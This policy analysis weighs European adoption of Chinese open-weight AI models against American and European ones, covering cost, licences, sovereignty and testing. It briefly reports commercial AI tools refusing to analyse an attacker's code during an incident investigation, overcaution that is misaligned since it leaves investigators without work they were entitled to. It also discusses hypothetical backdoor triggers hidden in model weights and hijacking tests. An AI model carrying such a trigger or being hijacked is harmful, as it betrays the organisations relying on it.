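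Several European cloud companies sell access to these models too, including OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom. None of the hosts that Mendès France checked warned customers about slanted answers.

The large German technology firm that reportedly dropped Mistral is probably the search engine Ecosia. It left OpenAI for Mistral in May, then switched in October to Melious, a German platform that offers several open-weight models, including Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, said that costs had roughly halved and quality had improved (TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026)). He also complained of overloaded servers and said Mistral was a year behind its competitors (Onizuka's *Ecosia lâche Mistral pour des IA chinoises* (2026)). These are one customer's figures, and Ecosia changed its supplier and its models at the same time,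 so part of the saving may come from Melious rather than the change of models.

### How much cheaper they are

Frontier models cost about five times as much as open ones and are about four months ahead, according to a Mozilla report cited in the newsletter TechFreedom. The comparison covers open models in general, and Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology.

Companies that have switched report large savings. *Chinesische große Sprachmodelle erobern internationale Unternehmen* (王, 2026), an article for a Chinese state outlet, gives several American examples. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June and said this saved millions of dollars. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks. A state outlet will pick success stories, but the companies' executives made these statements publicly.

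The price per token is only part of the cost. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz (2026) points out that getting good results from a weaker model takes time and expensive expertise, which is sometimes not worth it. Suppose an organisation pays €100,000 a year for a closed model and could get an open one for a fifth of that. It would save €80,000, roughly what one engineer costs, so it would gain nothing if it had to hire one. An organisation with a bill of €1 million would save €800,000 and might still need only one or two engineers. Low prices are therefore a much stronger reason for heavy users to choose an open model than for a small town hall.

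### The case for using them

The Economist argued in January 2026 that Europe should be pragmatic and open up to Chinese open models. Küsters, who disagrees, summarises the argument in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*: the models are almost as powerful as their American competitors, cost far less, and insure Europe against being shut out of the American market.

The insurance argument became more convincing in June, when US export controls cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models. A model on a hospital's own server would have kept working. But an open-weight model protects only organisations that have prepared for a cut-off. If the hospital rents Qwen from an American cloud company, the US government could interrupt that service too. An organisation that has never tested its substitute model may also find that half its software doesn't work with the new model.

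Barczentewicz makes a more limited case. He thinks that many public and private tasks don't need the best model, and he uses two fairly small Qwen models for legal research. For harder projects, he has a frontier model assign tasks to cheaper ones such as GLM-5.2 and check the results. If Europe can run these "good enough" models itself, other countries have less leverage over it.

He also warns against concluding that Europe can do without American models. In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months can be decisive, because an attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to protect everything. Such a lead can also be decisive in military and intelligence work and in parts of finance. He therefore wants Europe to build data centres and host American companies' computing there, so that cutting Europe off would also hurt customers in the United States. This would take years, and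 a government that sees a threat to national security may accept the damage, but it is one of the few proposals that would give Europe some bargaining power.

Control over data, another common argument for the Chinese models, is a good reason to run any model locally, including Mistral's Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo. Any downloaded model also protects against an American cut-off. Only performance and price favour the Chinese models, and Ergo has reduced their performance lead to about three months.

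### The case against, and how much of it concerns the weights

Küsters, who works at the German think tank cep, objects that The Economist's insurance policy ignores China, and that Europe could find itself dependent on the wrong side if tensions over Taiwan escalated. This is less of a problem for weights that an organisation already has, because Beijing cannot switch them off. The exception would be a hidden trigger, such as Küsters's example of a backdoor that activates in a Taiwan crisis, but nobody appears to have publicly shown one in a major Chinese model.

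European organisations that use Chinese open-weight models depend on China for future versions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. The Chinese commerce ministry proposed approval rules in October. An organisation that lost access to updates could keep using its old model, but it would fall behind. This could matter within months for finding software flaws, given how quickly the models' hacking skills have improved, but might not matter for years for summarising letters.

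Küsters also makes the familiar points about political slant, whose importance depends on the task. Slant is a serious defect in a tool that briefs diplomats but almost irrelevant in one that sorts invoices.

#### What the licences say

Hays argues that companies that adopt Chinese models bind themselves to contracts shaped by Chinese regulation. One of his examples is DeepSeek's licence for V3, which, unlike some other AI licences, doesn't ban using the model in policing, the courts or asylum decisions. This is a weak objection, because the missing ban doesn't oblige anyone to use the model that way, and the AI Act applies in Europe whatever the licence permits.

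His other example, a Tencent licence, is more worrying. It forbids any use that "violates or disrespects the social ethics and moral standards" of other countries or regions. Hays thinks this could prohibit an honest description of the Cultural Revolution, and he writes that any dispute would go to a Chinese court. But Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, so European organisations have a simpler reason to avoid those models.

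The objections don't apply to DeepSeek's current models. V4.1-Flash is under the MIT License, which is 166 words long by Hays's count and has no terms on social ethics or Chinese courts. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, another standard licence that Hays considers compatible with openness. Moonshot released the original Kimi K2 under the MIT text with one added condition, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Hardly any European public body would reach either limit.

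The House committees report that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A developer can set new terms for its next model, though it generally can't withdraw the rights it granted for an earlier one. So the argument is weak for most European users today but could become stronger, and an organisation should read the licence for the exact version it wants to use. Even the MIT License excludes all warranties, so the user has practically no claim against the developer if the model makes an expensive mistake.

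#### Harm to European developers

Küsters thinks European models such as Mistral's are good enough for most industrial uses, especially since small models trained for one task often beat large general ones. Ecosia's experience contradicts him, at least for a consumer search engine. The Centre for Future Generations wrote that Mistral was 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems and charged more per token, but this was before Mistral Large 4 came out.

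The worry is that a European developer that loses customers will have less money for its next model, and will then lose more customers. Mistral had another setback in October, when the German government confirmed that it had withdrawn from a planned project with Mistral and SAP and had no plans to buy from Mistral. 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the newspaper Die Welt, says that the French and German governments announced the project in November 2025 as a model for AI in public administration. The German government gave no reason for withdrawing and did not switch to Chinese models. One suggested explanation is competition from the German company Aleph Alpha, which has merged with Canada's Cohere.

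Cheap Chinese models are only one of Mistral's problems. According to Bitkom's survey, the products German companies use are overwhelmingly American. A ban on Chinese models would probably push many of their users towards American models instead of French ones.

In *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (杨, 2026), Kroll argues that Europe missed the first phase of AI development but can now build on other people's open models without spending billions on training. He also doubts that Mistral is truly sovereign, because it depends on money from international investors. Europeans who build products on Qwen create some European business, but they don't learn how to train a frontier model.

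### Positions in between

Many organisations have options between full reliance and a complete ban. The simplest is to allow Chinese models only on European servers. This controls where the data goes but doesn't remove any faults in the weights.

Another option is to test first. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) stresses that even a locally run model needs testing, access controls and oversight. ENISA and the JRC could save small organisations a lot of work by publishing their test tasks and results. A town hall would still have to test its own setup, because the instructions and tools around a model change its behaviour.

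Organisations can also restrict the models to certain tasks. The French government's digital directorate recommends DeepSeek only for programming. This is a sensible precaution against biased text, but it allows a use with greater security risk, since a flaw in government software could do more damage than a biased paragraph. It might be better to choose tasks by how much harm an unnoticed error could cause. By that measure, organisations could use the models to translate a canteen menu but not to control a substation.

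The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants Europe both to prepare for the misuse of models it doesn't control and to direct some of the roughly €2 trillion that EU public bodies spend each year towards European open-weight developers. It opposes a blanket requirement to use those developers' models, because public services forced to use a clearly inferior model would suffer and could discredit the policy. It also suggests that buyers insist on a way out of proprietary systems. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, wants companies to give European providers a chance and says that smaller, specialised models are enough for many uses.

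These positions are compatible. A city could run Qwen on a European server for routine summaries, keep it out of the control systems for its waterworks, and buy a Mistral model for the mayor's office. The case for Chinese models seems fairly good for routine work that the city can check, provided it has already tested a replacement. The case is much weaker for critical systems, because the savings from a cheaper model can't make up for even a small chance of a serious failure.

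#### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would sort cloud and AI services for public bodies into four "assurance levels", with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. Barczentewicz approves of this gradation but thinks the ownership restrictions at the upper levels would shut out American providers.

The proposal includes two ways around these restrictions. The EU could recognise a provider's home country as an "associated third country", except at the highest level. But a country would be disqualified if its rules impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, which, read literally, covers any country with export controls. A public body could also buy from an excluded provider if it had no reasonable alternative, though it might first have to hold a tender and find no other provider. Barczentewicz fears that defence and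 intelligence services, which most need the best models, would lose access to them as a result.

The effect on Chinese weights depends on whether CADA's ownership rules cover only the company that provides the service or also the origin of the weights. If only the provider counts, a French host could offer Qwen to a ministry at a level that is closed to Anthropic. If the origin also counts, public bodies could lose both American services and Chinese models for sensitive work, and would have to make do with European ones. CADA was still a proposal when Barczentewicz wrote, so lawmakers had time to settle this.

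CADA would also speed up permits for data centres, with a target of less than twelve months per project. Barczentewicz objects that it leaves environmental reviews unchanged and creates no right to a grid connection, so a company could get its permit within a year and then wait years for electricity. This matters for all open-weight models, because European organisations can only run them in Europe if there are enough machines there.

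### The American debate

In Washington, the debate is already about restrictions. On 20 November, two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the source of several claims above. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote the report. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they began the investigation in April and examined both the risks and whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

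The chairmen present five findings:

1. Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and there is no competitive American alternative. (Amazon released Ergo eleven days later.)
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.
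4. China distributes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss some of them.

The report uses three companies as case studies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in it that any of them broke the law. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The combined minimum is only $125,000, so the number of families is little indication of how much DoorDash uses them.

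The chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. The company estimated it would need six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. An organisation can therefore avoid much of the problem by keeping its software independent of any one model. The chairmen's warning that copies are hard to trace is more convincing, since anyone can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product.

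They also cite attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attacks show why the spread of capable models is dangerous, but they are not a reason to avoid using those models in a European office, because the banks would have been attacked whatever model their own staff used.

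The report makes twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The EU could easily copy this idea, which would help even organisations that have no objection to Chinese models find out which models they are running.

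The debate is already affecting companies. *Cursor erwägt den Abschied von chinesischen KI-Modellen* (Dobler, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Cursor's maker is considering replacing its Chinese models. A strong American model solves the dependence problem for the chairmen, but a European ministry that adopted one would be replacing a Chinese supplier with an American one, whose government cut off access in June.

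### A warning from a competitor

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Bloomberg TV in Dublin on 14 October that businesses using cheap Chinese models were taking a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's head of international had said a few hours earlier that open models carry more risk by definition.

Both companies lose money when customers switch to free open models, and Friar put OpenAI's annualised revenue at close to $50 billion. Constantin also points out that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face and reached four Australian government agencies this year. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers to go through more than 17,000 actions.

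Friar's interest doesn't make her wrong. CAISI's hijacking tests support her on DeepSeek's R1-0528, but much less on GLM-5.2. Her warning about "Chinese models" is too broad, and a buyer would do better to look at the results for a particular version.

### What the Chinese side says

Chinese replies come mostly from experts in state media. In August, after the House committees asked DoorDash for information, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted industry experts who called the request politically driven. They said it reflected American fears of losing technological dominance and would raise costs for companies and consumers. Higher costs are plausible, given the savings companies report. But the lawmakers' motives have no bearing on whether the technical findings are correct.

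Chen Jing of the Institute for Technology and Strategy Research told the same newspaper in July that foreign developers used to avoid Chinese models because they were clearly worse. He said that now that the gap is acceptable, the models' cost advantage is impossible to ignore. Zhipu gave the most substantial reply from a developer, defending open access on behalf of small security teams. No Chinese official or developer appears to have commented publicly on the ENISA and JRC tests.

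### Which arguments a test could change

| Argument | Result that would strengthen it | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are good enough for most work | They match closed models on real office tasks in several EU languages | They make rare but expensive mistakes that closed models avoid |
| They save money | Each correctly finished task costs less, including hardware and staff time | Retries and checking use up the saving |
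| They protect against an American cut-off | An organisation switches to one in a trial and its services keep running | Important functions fail after the switch |
| They create a new dependence | Quality drops sharply when another model takes over | A European or American model does the same job with few changes |
| Their slant makes them unsuitable | Slant appears in the organisation's ordinary work | Instructions and filters remove it in every language the organisation uses |
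| They may contain backdoors | A tester finds a trigger that works every time | A thorough search of the weights finds nothing, which is only weak evidence |
| European models are an adequate substitute | Large 4 comes close on the same tasks at a similar total cost | It needs far more correction or costs much more |

The JRC's comparison of Chinese, American and European models could provide evidence for the first and last rows if it uses realistic tasks and publishes the results for each task. Each organisation has to do the trial switch itself. This takes little effort, because staff only need to run last month's work through a second model and compare the answers.

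Tests can't show what the Chinese government will allow its companies to publish next year or whether the US government will cut off access again. They also can't show whether a developer obtained its training data through fraudulent accounts, although similarities between two models' answers may raise suspicion. Lawyers have to assess the licences. Even if the Chinese models turned out to be better, cheaper and perfectly safe, European governments could still decide to pay more for a Mistral model because they want the skills and the industry in Europe. The JRC can measure how much worse or more expensive that model is, but governments would have to judge for themselves how much the independence is worth.
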